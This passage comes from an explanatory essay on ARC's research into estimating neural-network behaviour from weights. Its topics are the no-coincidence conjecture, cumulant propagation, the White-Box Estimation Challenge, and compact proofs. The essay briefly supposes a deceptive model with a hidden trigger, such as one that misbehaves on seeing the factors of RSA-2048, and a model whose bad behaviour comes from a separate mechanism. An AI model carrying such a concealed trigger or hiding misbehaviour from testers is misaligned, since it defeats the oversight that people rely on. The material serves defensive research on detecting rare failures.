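This probability is about 1 in 10^445 for n = 10 and about 1 in 2^1,500,000 for n = 20. ARC suggests drawing a random circuit as n² layers of n gates, where each gate permutes the eight possible values of three bits in one of 40,320 ways. With n = 20 there are fewer than 2^232,000 such circuits, so we shouldn't expect even one of them to be zero-avoiding by luck. Jacob Hilton, another ARC researcher, stresses this point.

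Yet zero-avoiding circuits exist, and the simplest one negates every bit. An input that ends in n zeros then gives an output that ends in n ones, and the advice only needs to state that each of the last n wires passes through a single NOT gate. The estimate of e^(−2^n) fails here because this circuit does not behave like a random shuffle. According to the conjecture, every zero-avoiding circuit has some special structure that a short string can describe to V.

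An explanation of this kind can fall well short of a proof. ARC gives the example of a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no discernible pattern. The first n bits don't affect how the output ends, so only 2^n cases matter, each with a 2^(−n) chance of producing a bad output. About 1/e of such circuits, or 37%, will therefore be zero-avoiding, and there may be nothing more to say about why. V has to accept all of these, so the fact that the first n bits are unchanged must be enough for it to accept. It will then also accept the other 63%, which do produce a bad output. If a bad output stood for a disaster, V's acceptance would mean that safety was not an astonishing coincidence, but it would not show that the circuit is safe.

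### Formulations that failed

ARC began with graphs rather than circuits. The graphs have three groups of n points, and each pair of points from different groups is joined with probability about 1/√n. A typical graph has around n^1.5 triangles. Chance is extremely unlikely to produce one with n^(1.75+ε) triangles, for any fixed ε above zero, and there is always advice that explains the excess to a linear-time verifier. Roughly speaking, so many triangles force the lines between two of the groups to follow a much stronger pattern than chance would produce, and the advice describes that pattern. The principle is true in this case, but ARC decided that the setting was too simple to be informative.

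The first version for circuits was about ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. It had two faults. First, always outputting 1 isn't surprising, because ordinary gates can merge different inputs, and after many random layers most circuits give the same output for every input. Second, a verifier needs no explanation, because it can run the circuit on seven random inputs and accept if every output is 1. A circuit that always outputs 1 passes this test, while a random function passes with probability 1/128.

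ARC then tried circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, where the surprising property is that the output is never all zeros. This stops the verifier from relying on samples, because even a random function gives all zeros on only one input in 2^n. But random circuits of this kind still tend to merge different inputs, so the final version uses reversible gates, which can't merge them.

The choice of gates still matters. The Toffoli gate, a popular reversible gate, flips one bit when two others are both 1. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates leaves a string of zeros unchanged, so it is never zero-avoiding. If the conjecture covered only such circuits, a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy it. ARC avoids this by allowing all 40,320 reversible gates on three bits. ARC accepts that a clever use of sampling might make even this version trivially true, in which case it would change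 the wording again.

### Between 99% and 100%

Deciding whether a circuit is zero-avoiding is coNP-hard. To show this, ARC starts from any ordinary circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, and builds a reversible circuit on three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. The new circuit leaves everything unchanged if D(x) = 1 and negates every bit of z if D(x) = 0. It is reversible, since running it twice restores the input. An input that ends in n zeros is one where z is all zeros. If D(x) = 1 for some x, that x gives an output that also ends in n zeros. If D(x) = 0 for every x, the output always ends in n ones. So the new circuit is zero-avoiding exactly when D never outputs 1, which is a coNP-complete question about D. (ARC's footnote says "satisfiable", meaning that D does output 1 on some input, but its own construction gives "unsatisfiable".)

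Now suppose V made no mistakes, so that no advice could make it accept a circuit that isn't zero-avoiding. The advice would then be a witness that a circuit is zero-avoiding, which would put a coNP-hard problem in NP and imply NP = coNP. Few complexity theorists believe that, and ARC's researchers don't either. They think that lowering the requirement from 100% to 99% changes the problem completely. A perfect verifier has to determine whether each circuit is zero-avoiding, but if V can wrongly accept 1% of circuits, it only has to detect something non-random about the circuit that *could* make it zero-avoiding.

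In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, De Bona tests how wide this gap is by trying to reduce V's mistakes. The circuits that V wrongly accepts form a set in NP, because a witness can consist of the advice that made V accept and an input that gives a bad output. Deciding whether a circuit fails to be zero-avoiding is NP-complete, so an efficient translation turns every wrongly accepted circuit into one that isn't zero-avoiding, and every other circuit into one that is. The new verifier accepts C only if V accepts both C and its translation. A zero-avoiding circuit still passes, because its translation is zero-avoiding too. A wrongly accepted circuit is now rejected if V rejects its translation.

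This works only if some of the translations fall outside V's remaining mistakes. De Bona therefore assumes that one can always choose a translation for which at least a fixed fraction δ do. Each round then multiplies the error rate by at most 1 − δ. If δ were 10%, 88 rounds would reduce an error rate of 1% to less than one in a million. However, the bounds on advice length and running time grow rapidly. If a translation takes quadratic time, each round doubles their exponents.

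De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, and requiring it to hold at ever smaller error rates does make it look less likely. Hilton replied that the amplified version seems plausible to him, given how fast the required resources may grow, and that he doesn't see why the extra assumption should be true. A stronger assumption, under which those resources grew much more slowly, would be too strong. There are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, so the error rate could be made low enough to leave no mistakes, and the conjecture would become equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC doubts that anyone will show this easily.

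No one seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture, and there are reasons to think no one will soon. If NP = coNP, a perfect verifier exists, and the conjecture is true as long as zero-avoiding circuits are rare. A refutation would therefore prove that NP ≠ coNP, and hence that P ≠ NP, which is the most famous open problem in the field. ARC suspects that the conjecture can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they probably can't rule out that some circuit is zero-avoiding by luck.

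One also can't refute the conjecture by building a strange family of circuits and proving that each one is zero-avoiding, because V could include a proof checker and take the proof as advice. Obfuscating the circuit that negates every bit doesn't work either, because the advice can contain the original circuit and the random choices made during obfuscation, and V can repeat the process and compare the results. Neyman points out that an indirect refutation is still possible, which would show that every verifier misses some zero-avoiding circuit without identifying that circuit. Such an argument could persuade most people even if it rested on unproved cryptographic assumptions.

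### A version for random neural networks

Reversible circuits don't look much like neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) find that, with some activation functions but not others, a network with random weights behaves enough like a random function for the same question to make sense.

They draw every weight from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, set the biases to zero, and scale the weights so that the typical size of the sums stays the same from layer to layer. They then feed in two different inputs and follow the correlation k between the two resulting sums at a unit. If the activation function is σ and z is a standard Gaussian variable (with mean 0 and variance 1), the correlation in the next layer is

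C(k) = (a₀² + a₁² k + 2 a₂² k² + 6 a₃² k³ + …) / E[σ(z)²].

The numbers a₀, a₁ and so on describe the shape of σ, and E stands for the average over z. The first, a₀, is the average of σ(z). If it isn't zero, even two unrelated inputs become correlated after one layer, because every unit adds the same average amount to both. When a₀ is zero, a correlation of zero stays at zero, and Dunbar and Aaronson prove that all other correlations strictly between −1 and 1 shrink towards zero, exponentially fast in the number of layers, for any σ that isn't a straight line.

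ReLU is never negative, and its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Two unrelated inputs have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. So a deep random ReLU network gives nearly the same output, up to scale, for every input. Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU prevents this. A correlation of 0.50 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and eventually shrinks by about 27% per layer. Tanh, an S-shaped curve through the origin, already has an average of zero.

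Aaronson's blog post about this result mistakenly gives the constant as 1/√π. With that constant, the correlation would settle at about 0.29 instead of zero. He also says that the "usual sigmoid" works, which is true of tanh but not of the logistic function, the one usually called the sigmoid, because its values are all positive.

The proof about correlations is complete for infinitely wide networks, where the sums are exactly Gaussian. For networks of finite width, Dunbar and Aaronson rely on an approximation from a 2022 textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, which expands the distribution in powers of 1/width and drops all but the first terms. For most activation functions, the dropped terms stay small only if the width grows exponentially with the depth. A network of width n can then have only about log n layers, and the remaining dependence between outputs shrinks only as a power of n.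 In random reversible circuits, the dependence between outputs is exponentially small. In both cases, near-independence for a small, fixed number of inputs doesn't by itself justify multiplying the probabilities for exponentially many inputs, so that step remains heuristic.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs, each 1 or −1, and n outputs. The surprising property is that no input makes every output negative. The printed version requires a verifier that accepts every network with this property and rejects 99% of random networks. This is impossible if, as expected, about 37% of random networks have the property, since there are 2^n inputs and each makes all n outputs negative with probability 2^(−n). Aaronson's blog post uses 2n input bits, which lowers the share to about e^(−2^n), and this is presumably the version they intended. He suggests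 thinking of the all-negative output as the one where the AI kills everyone. An explanation would then be a reason why a network never produces that output, even though a random network almost certainly would on some input.

### Is there always a reason?

Dunbar and Aaronson take no side on their conjecture, but in his blog post Aaronson says he is sceptical. He thinks a network that has the unlikely property might by default have it for some "totally inscrutable and obfuscated reason". Neyman reports that many theoretical computer scientists think ARC's conjecture is false, though he has discussed it with only a few professors.

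ARC's experiments with small reversible circuits mildly support the conjecture. Neyman says that when ARC's researchers picked zero-avoiding ones at random, they could see at a glance why each was zero-avoiding. But the simplest structures probably explain most small examples, whereas the conjecture covers every zero-avoiding circuit of every size, including the most contrived.

Gowers's principle may not apply to individual circuits. Gowers limits it to statements that are "sufficiently natural", and the statement that one particular circuit with a million gates is zero-avoiding isn't natural in any ordinary sense. A sceptic can add that mathematics is full of arbitrary truths, such as the fact that some particular program stops after exactly 15,000 steps. Nobody expects such a fact to have a deeper explanation than a step-by-step run of the program.

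ARC responds by replacing naturalness with a count. Hilton gives the example of a possibility that takes 10 bits to specify and should come true 1% of the time. There are 1,024 such possibilities, so about ten will come true by chance, and none of these needs a reason. A coincidence needs a reason only if it is too unlikely for chance to have produced it anywhere among the statements of that length. Zero-avoiding circuits easily pass this test, as the figures for n = 20 show. The test is a sensible way to make "surprising" precise, and it excludes the arbitrary truths. But it doesn't show that the reason must be short. A circuit could be zero-avoiding because of a global pattern in its gates that takes exponentially many steps to describe or check, and the counting argument doesn't rule this out.

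ARC cares about the answer because a trained network is itself surprising. Its loss on the training data is far lower than that of a network with random weights, and ARC infers that something in its structure must explain this. The explanation need not make sense to a person. ARC wants to use it in algorithms that estimate the chance of a rare disaster, or that detect when a model produces an ordinary-looking output for an unusual reason. It would have to cover the whole network, including every memorised fact, such as the fact that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". ARC's best guess is that it would be a statistical model of the network's internal activity, and that model might well be about as large as the network.

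If the conjecture is false, ARC says it might lose faith that networks are explainable and move to a different line of research. Dunbar and Aaronson go further, saying that inscrutable circuits could then be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. That seems too strong. A refutation would show that every verifier misses some zero-avoiding circuits, but these might be rare circuits that no training process would produce. Even if the conjecture is true, it may be of little practical help, because good advice could exist without our having a method for finding it. If someone obfuscated a network on purpose, the advice might be a secret that only they know.

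## The case for estimating behaviour from the weights instead of by sampling

Suppose a model does something disastrous on one input in 10^18. A developer who tried a billion random inputs a second would wait about 30 years, on average, to see it once. A more realistic test of a million inputs would almost certainly find no failures, and that result would rule out only failure rates above about three in a million.

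A failure this rare matters mainly because the kinds of input a model receives can change after release. If they stayed the same, a billion prompts a day would take nearly three million years to produce one failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. No tester can write that prompt today, but ARC would still like to train the behaviour out of the model.

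ARC proposes working out the failure rate from the model's structure. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and an investigator learns by studying the model and the detector that the conditions are independent. If each holds on one input in a million, the failure rate is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples in all, whereas estimating the failure rate by sampling outputs alone would take about 10^18.

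These figures are minimums, because a million samples contain on average only one example of a one-in-a-million event, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. To estimate the probability of each condition to within about 10%, the investigator would need 100 million samples per condition. Blind sampling would need around 10^20 for similar accuracy, so measuring the conditions separately still takes far fewer samples.

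The method requires the three conditions to be independent. Suppose that, one time in a million when the first condition holds, it causes the other two to hold as well. The failure rate is then about 10^−12, a million times higher than the estimate, and three million samples would almost certainly not reveal the link. The investigator needs a reason, found in the model's structure, to believe that no such link exists. The method applies to a network the same presumption of independence that heuristic arguments start from.

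### What "mechanistic" means

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if the estimator deduces it from the structure of the network, without assuming that untried inputs resemble the ones it has tried. Suppose a network reads 20 bits and outputs 0 or 1, and the estimator starts with only a crude argument suggesting that the average output is 0. It then runs the network on 100 of the 1,048,576 possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would now give an estimate of 1. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001. This counts the 100 observed 1s and keeps the estimate of 0 for the remaining inputs, because the estimator has no structural reason to treat the tried inputs as evidence about the rest.

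This looks perverse, and the answer is badly wrong if the network does always output 1. ARC replies that there should then be a short explanation of why the output is always 1, and that the estimator can return 1 once it receives that explanation. The strictness makes more sense if an output of 1 stands for safe behaviour, because inferring that a model is safe from 100 safe outputs fails when the model is deceptive.

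ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its rule of thumb, which it admits is not entirely correct, is that a mechanistic algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling. A conjecture that uses the word is therefore not yet precise enough to prove or refute. ARC's researchers say their opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to guide their work.

### Why deduction might keep up with sampling

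Sampling is hard to beat because random samples are usually representative for any network. To explain why deduction might do as well, ARC imagines a circuit with 100 input bits. A naive estimate that treats every gate's inputs as independent gives an average output of 0.50, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. If the gap is too large to be an accident, something in the circuit must explain it, and that explanation can be supplied as advice.

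One possible explanation is that different gates reuse the same inputs. In the circuit (x1 and x2) and (x2 and x3), the naive argument multiplies the two gates' averages, 1/4 each, and gets 1/16. The true average is 1/8, because the output is 1 only when all three bits are 1. Advice that both gates share x2 is enough to correct the estimate without running the circuit.

Or perhaps only the first 10 bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 settings happen to give 1. The 49% needs no explanation, since it is well within the range of luck for 1,024 coin flips. The only advice the estimator needs is that the other 90 bits don't matter. It can then get the exact answer by trying all 1,024 settings, which takes about a tenth of the runs that sampling needed for a rough answer.

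If there were time for only 512 runs, the estimator would try 512 of the settings and count the others as half ones and half zeros. Its typical error would be about 0.011, against 0.022 for 512 random samples. This modest improvement explains why ARC's general conjecture is only that deduction should match sampling. Some of what a network does is effectively random, and we can find out about that part only by computing it.

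### The matching sampling principle

The conjecture concerns a network, or any other program with adjustable numbers θ, that takes two inputs, c and x. ARC calls c the context. We can think of c as the first half of a prompt and x as the second half. For a given c, we want to know the average output over random x. Sampling estimates this average by running the network on 1/ε² random choices of x, where ε is a tolerance we choose. The expected squared error is then ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs.

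The matching sampling principle (MSP) says that for every architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights θ there is a string of advice π no longer than a constant times the length of θ, such that for every ε:

1. The estimator runs in time proportional to 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Averaged over random contexts c, its squared error is at most ε² times the average variance of the output.
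3. The estimator is mechanistic.

ARC's first version had no context and, ignoring the word "mechanistic", was trivially true, because the advice could state the average output and the estimator could copy it. Adding a context c prevents this. If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 averages, too many to list in advice about as long as the network. The advice must instead contain information about how the network works that helps with whichever c comes up. The error condition applies to the average over contexts, not to every context, because c might itself encode an arbitrary program, and advice that can't depend on c couldn't explain every such program.

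The principle is bold because it would imply that one can estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the two networks' strategies, without having them play. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at ARC point this out in a paper described below.

For rare failures, however, the principle is surprisingly easy to satisfy. Suppose a network fails with probability 10^−18 in every context, and the estimator has time for a million runs. The variance is then about 10^−18, so condition 2 allows a squared error of 10^−24, or a typical error of 10^−12. That is a million times larger than the failure rate, so an estimator that returned 0 would pass. Matching sampling is not enough here, and ARC wants to do much better. It expects that an estimator able to match sampling on *every* network would beat it by a wide margin on networks with a lot of structure, such as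 trained ones, but the principle doesn't imply this. Like the no-coincidence conjecture, the principle is also only a claim that good advice exists, not that anyone can find it.

### Cumulant propagation by hand

ARC's main method for estimating a network's average output is cumulant propagation, which starts from a description of the inputs and works out a description of each layer in turn. A very small network shows how this works and what can go wrong.

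Suppose a hidden unit has weights 3 and 4, and its inputs x1 and x2 are independent standard Gaussian variables. The weighted sum, 3x1 + 4x2, is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. ReLU turns the negative half of this distribution into zeros. The mean output is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, which we calculated without running the unit on any input.

Now suppose the network has a second hidden unit with weights 4 and 3. Its sum has the same distribution, so its mean output is also 1.99. An output unit subtracts the second unit's output from the first's and applies ReLU to the difference. The difference has mean 0, but the average of its positive part depends on how widely it varies, which we can't work out from the two means.

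Each hidden unit's output has variance 25/2 − 25/(2π), or about 8.52. If the two outputs were independent, their difference would have variance 17.04 and standard deviation 4.13. Treating the difference as Gaussian would then give a mean output of 4.13/√(2π), or about 1.65. But the hidden units receive the same inputs. Their sums have covariance 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and correlation 0.96, so their outputs are usually similar and nearly cancel when subtracted. With this correlation included, the variance of the difference is only 0.94, and the estimate falls to 0.39.

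The true answer is 1/(2√π), or about 0.28. The remaining error comes from treating the difference as Gaussian. On 45% of inputs both hidden units are off and the difference is exactly 0, so its distribution has a spike at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same variance.

Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first cumulant of a variable is its mean and the second is its variance, or the covariance when there are two variables. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is and the fourth how heavy its tails are. For a Gaussian, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero, so the higher ones measure how far a distribution departs from being Gaussian. In this example the third is zero by symmetry, and correcting for the fourth lowers the estimate from 0.39 to 0.34.

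| What the estimate takes into account | Estimated mean output |
|---|---|
| Means and variances, presuming independence | 1.65 |
| The covariance as well | 0.39 |
| The fourth cumulant as well | 0.34 |
| Exact answer | 0.28 |

A network with only two hidden units is hard to estimate from a few cumulants. In a wide random network, each sum has hundreds of weakly related terms, so its distribution is much closer to a Gaussian and a few cumulants are enough for a good estimate.

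### The theorem for wide random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turns this method into an algorithm with a proven guarantee. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network like the one in the example, where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The paper's MLPs have n inputs, n outputs and n units in each hidden layer, and their inputs are standard Gaussian variables. The weights are random too, but the algorithm receives the weights of one particular network and has to estimate that network's average output. In terms of the matching sampling principle, the weights are the context c, there is no trained part θ, and the estimator needs no advice.

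The algorithm tracks all cumulants up to some order K. When a layer multiplies by its weights, the cumulants change by a simple exact rule. When the layer applies its activation function, the algorithm replaces the function with a series of polynomials (a Hermite expansion, which gives the best fit for Gaussian inputs) and keeps only the most important terms.

Dropping terms is safe for the covariance of two different units but not for a unit's own variance. For ReLU and sums with mean 0, keeping only the first term means dividing the covariance of the sums by 4. If the two sums in the example had a covariance of 1, this shortcut would give 0.250 when the true value is 0.253. Applied to a unit's own variance of 25, it gives 6.25 when the true value is 8.52. Widening the network shrinks the error for different units, because their covariances get smaller, but not the error in a unit's own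 variance. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate terms that repeat a unit separately and more accurately, and for odd K they also track one extra total from the next order. When they removed these adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

The main theorem compares running times. One run of the network takes about n² steps per layer. Sampling needs 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error of about ε², so it takes time of order n²/ε². The basic version of cumulant propagation reaches the same error in the same time, up to a constant factor. A faster version stores the higher cumulants in compressed form and takes time of order n/ε², a factor of n less.

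The theorem has several conditions:

- The number of layers is fixed while the width n grows. The constants hidden in "of order" can depend on the number of layers.
- The weights are independent Gaussian variables with variance 2/n, and the error is an average over such networks. An unlucky or maliciously chosen network could do worse.
- The activation functions are polynomials, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe that they could extend the proof to general activation functions with more work.
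- For the faster version, ε² must be at most of order 1/n². At width 256, ignoring constants, this is the accuracy that sampling reaches after about 65,000 runs. Nor can ε shrink faster than every fixed power of 1/n.

The main weakness of estimating from the weights is depth. The squared error falls as 1/n^K with width n, but Wu and colleagues conjecture that it grows as L^K with the number of hidden layers L, and their experiments roughly support this. Doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error by 8 for K = 3 and by 16 for K = 4, whereas the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth. Matching sampling remains an open problem for very deep random networks, and for narrow ones when the estimate has to be extremely accurate.

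### What happened at width 256

A theorem about "sufficiently wide" networks could be true but apply only to networks too large for any computer, so Wu and colleagues also tested their algorithms on ReLU networks of up to 256 units per layer. They used about 17 billion samples per network to get the correct answers. They measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

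With 2 hidden layers, the faster versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With 4, the factor was roughly 10 to 100 and occasionally higher, and the best algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. With 8, they did worse than sampling when K reached 4. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants could make the estimate worse, as one might expect when the distributions are far from Gaussian. Wu and colleagues also tried quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spaces its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, and it improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10.

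These comparisons make the method look more practical than it currently is. In a companion post, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center says that its algorithms are often slower than sampling in actual running time, because it made no serious attempt to optimise them for real hardware. The FLOP counts also leave out redundant arithmetic that a better program would avoid. Wu and colleagues expect more programming effort to solve the problem. This is plausible because matrix multiplication accounts for almost all the FLOPs in both methods, but nobody has yet shown it.

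### Rare events

The test on rare events is the most relevant to alignment. In a network with 4 hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the sum exceeds 3. Their algorithm, with K = 3, used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network.

Sampling with 5,695 runs cannot usefully estimate probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. Most of the time the event never occurs in the sample, so the estimate is 0. On the rare occasions when it does occur, the estimate is so much too high that always guessing 0 would be better. The cumulant method had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million, 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695. It outperformed every alternative tested until the probabilities fell to about two in a hundred million, nearly 10,000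 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

This is the best evidence so far that reading the weights can reveal something testing would miss, but the event is of a kind that is easy to estimate this way. In a wide random network the sum is nearly Gaussian, so its tail follows from a few cumulants, and high values arise from the same mechanism as ordinary ones. A deceptive model's misbehaviour might depend on a separate mechanism that ordinary inputs never activate, and which might therefore have little effect on the low-order cumulants of the model's activity on those inputs.

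Gabriel Wu and Hilton had earlier studied trained models in *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models* (2025). They estimated how often small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) would each produce a particular unlikely token on random inputs from a precisely specified distribution. One method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects the estimate for that search. The other, activation extrapolation, fits a probability distribution to the model's scores on ordinary inputs and uses its tail to estimate the probability of the rare token. Both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation.

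That ranking is awkward for ARC's position, because the winning method depends on finding inputs that lead to the rare output. A search can find such inputs for an unlikely word in a small model, but it would fail on the model whose trigger is the factors of RSA-2048.

### Training on an estimate

If an algorithm can estimate a network's average loss from its weights, it can also calculate which small changes to the weights would lower the estimate. ARC therefore hopes to train models against estimates that include the chance of a catastrophe. Ordinary training may never sample the catastrophe, in which case it doesn't train the model to avoid it.

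Wu and colleagues tried a miniature version, training a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16, both with 4 hidden layers. The student learned well without either network processing a sample, but slightly less efficiently than a student trained in the ordinary way with a similar amount of computation per step. Wu and colleagues suggest that the estimates got worse because training made the student's weights less random, and their guarantee covers only random weights. If so, the method becomes less accurate during training, which is what ARC wants to use it for.

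### Half-spaces, logic formulas and permanents

ARC has also looked for mechanistic estimators in problems that have little to do with networks, to see how general the approach is. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, for example, estimates the average of a product of many random factors.

One example is the intersection of half-spaces. Each of k random flat boundaries through the origin divides space into two halves, and the problem is to estimate the fraction of directions that lie on the chosen side of every boundary. This is also how often all k units in a layer of a random ReLU network are on at once. If the units were independent, the fraction would be 1/2^k. For the units with weights (3, 4) and (4, 3), that would be 25%, but the true figure is 45% because their weights point in similar directions.

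ARC's algorithm handles the conditions one at a time. It keeps a polynomial that approximates the function "all the conditions so far hold", multiplies it by the next condition, and replaces the result with the best-fitting polynomial of low degree. The estimate is the exact average of the final polynomial. The permitted degree depends on the time available. In 100 dimensions, with enough time to draw 10,000 samples, it is 2. ARC calls this alternation of exact steps and simplifications "deduction–projection", and cumulant propagation has the same form.

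A similar method estimates how many assignments of true and false satisfy a random 3SAT formula. Each clause rules out one assignment in eight, so if the clauses were independent, (7/8)^k of the assignments would satisfy all k clauses, or about 7% for 20 clauses. The algorithm then corrects for how the particular clauses overlap. This doesn't conflict with the theorems about how hard exact counting is, because the estimate only has to be as accurate as sampling, on average over random formulas.

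The third problem is estimating the permanent of a random table of zeros and ones. If the rows are workers, the columns are jobs and a 1 means that the worker can do the job, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job that they can do. ARC has not yet matched sampling on this problem, though it roughly matches or beats sampling on half-spaces and 3SAT, up to logarithmic factors. It earlier reported success with permanents of tables whose entries are 1 and −1, but has since pointed out that matching sampling is trivial for those tables because the terms summed to get the permanent are uncorrelated.

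Results like these encouraged ARC to conjecture that a mechanistic estimator can always do strictly better than sampling. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over N, the "cumulative squared error", grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. Specifically, the conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this sum finite, which would amount to a logarithmic speedup. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is true for several problems, including estimating the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logic formula. But the conjecture is false in general. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample and the disproof as part of a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC. The disproof shows that even a modest improvement on sampling isn't always possible, but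 it doesn't rule out the matching sampling principle, which doesn't require a speedup.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In June 2026 ARC invited the public to beat its algorithms at estimating the average outputs of random ReLU networks from their weights (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Entrants to the contest, which runs on AIcrowd, submit a program that must stay within a fixed FLOP budget for each network. The score is the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the budget used, and any fraction below one half counts as one half. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, although the organisers expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

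So far, sampling has done better. The best methods in Phase 1 of the challenge tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The warm-up round used networks with 256 units per layer and 8 hidden layers, and Phase 1 increased the depth to 32. For Phase 2, the organisers chose networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. Phase 2 has a closing date of 17 October 2026 and $100,000 in prizes, on top of the $50,000 for Phase 1.

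The Phase 1 result fits Wu and colleagues' conjecture about depth. If the squared error grows as (L/n)^K, it depends on the ratio of depth to width. That ratio was 1/64 in the paper's successful test with 4 hidden layers and 1/8 in Phase 1, which would make the squared error 512 times larger for K = 3. Phase 2 brings the ratio back to 1/64. The budget in both phases is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs, so sampling is about equally accurate in each. Phase 2 is therefore a fairer test of whether outsiders can improve on ARC's method, but a win there would leave the problem of depth unsolved, and the large language models that ARC ultimately cares about have many layers.

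*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one of the leading methods, which runs each network on a fixed set of input directions that a mathematical construction spreads very evenly. The entrant reports that it scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey written with help from a language model, found several strong entries built on the same construction. It also describes a mechanistic entry that tracked a compressed form of the fourth cumulants. At the last layer, this entry's error was 77% lower than that of ARC's method with K = 3, but nearly eight times that of the evenly spaced directions on the same networks.

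These accounts may not be typical. In the first version of *A technique census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry warned that few of the highest scorers had published anything. One entrant had looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented.

The evenly spaced directions also show why the lack of a definition of "mechanistic" matters. An entry that always uses the same directions involves no random sampling, so it passes ARC's rule of thumb. But it still runs the network on some inputs and assumes the rest will behave similarly, which is the kind of reasoning ARC wants to replace. ARC also awards a separate prize for ideas, at its own discretion. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, it says it is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in those that rely heavily on sampling.

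## The case for strict proofs about particular trained networks

An estimate that assumes independence can be badly wrong when the assumption fails, with no sign of the error in the estimate itself. A proof doesn't have this weakness. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove bounds on the accuracy of particular trained networks, using what they had learned about how those networks work. They also propose using such proofs to measure understanding, on the grounds that a better understanding of a network allows a shorter proof and a tighter bound. ARC funded the work.

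If a task has a finite number of possible inputs, one can prove how accurate a network is without understanding how it works. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy. Running it on half of them, and getting the right answer each time, proves that its accuracy is at least 50%. The guarantee therefore grows in proportion to the computation. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *40 - Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross treats this method as the baseline that an explanation has to beat. Only the time it takes to check the proof counts, so researchers can spend months studying a network without making its proof any longer.

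Interpretability researchers more often test an explanation by removing or randomising the parts of the network it leaves out and checking whether the behaviour persists. Gross points out that the whole network would pass this test as an explanation of itself. But that explanation would not shorten a proof, because the proof would still require running the network on every input. Proof is also a stricter test, since it must allow for the worst effect the unexplained parts could have.

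### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting points, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network saw fewer than 2.5% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs in training, but on average the networks were right on 99.92% of all inputs. Each network has 8,320 weights and a single attention head, a component that gives each number in the input a share of attention and passes on an average weighted by those shares.

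The weights implement a simple method. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention, and the head copies whatever it attends to into the output. For the input 5, 17, 42, 9, the number 42 gets over 20 trillion times as much attention as 17. The task is harder when the numbers are close, because the largest gets a smaller share. For 41, 41, 42, 41, the 42 gets only a little over half of the total.

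Each proof has two parts. The first is a pen-and-paper theorem about a program that reads the weights of any network of this design and outputs a number. The theorem guarantees that this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The second part is the record of running that program on one network's actual weights. This record is much the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. (The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round. They leave closing that gap to future work.)

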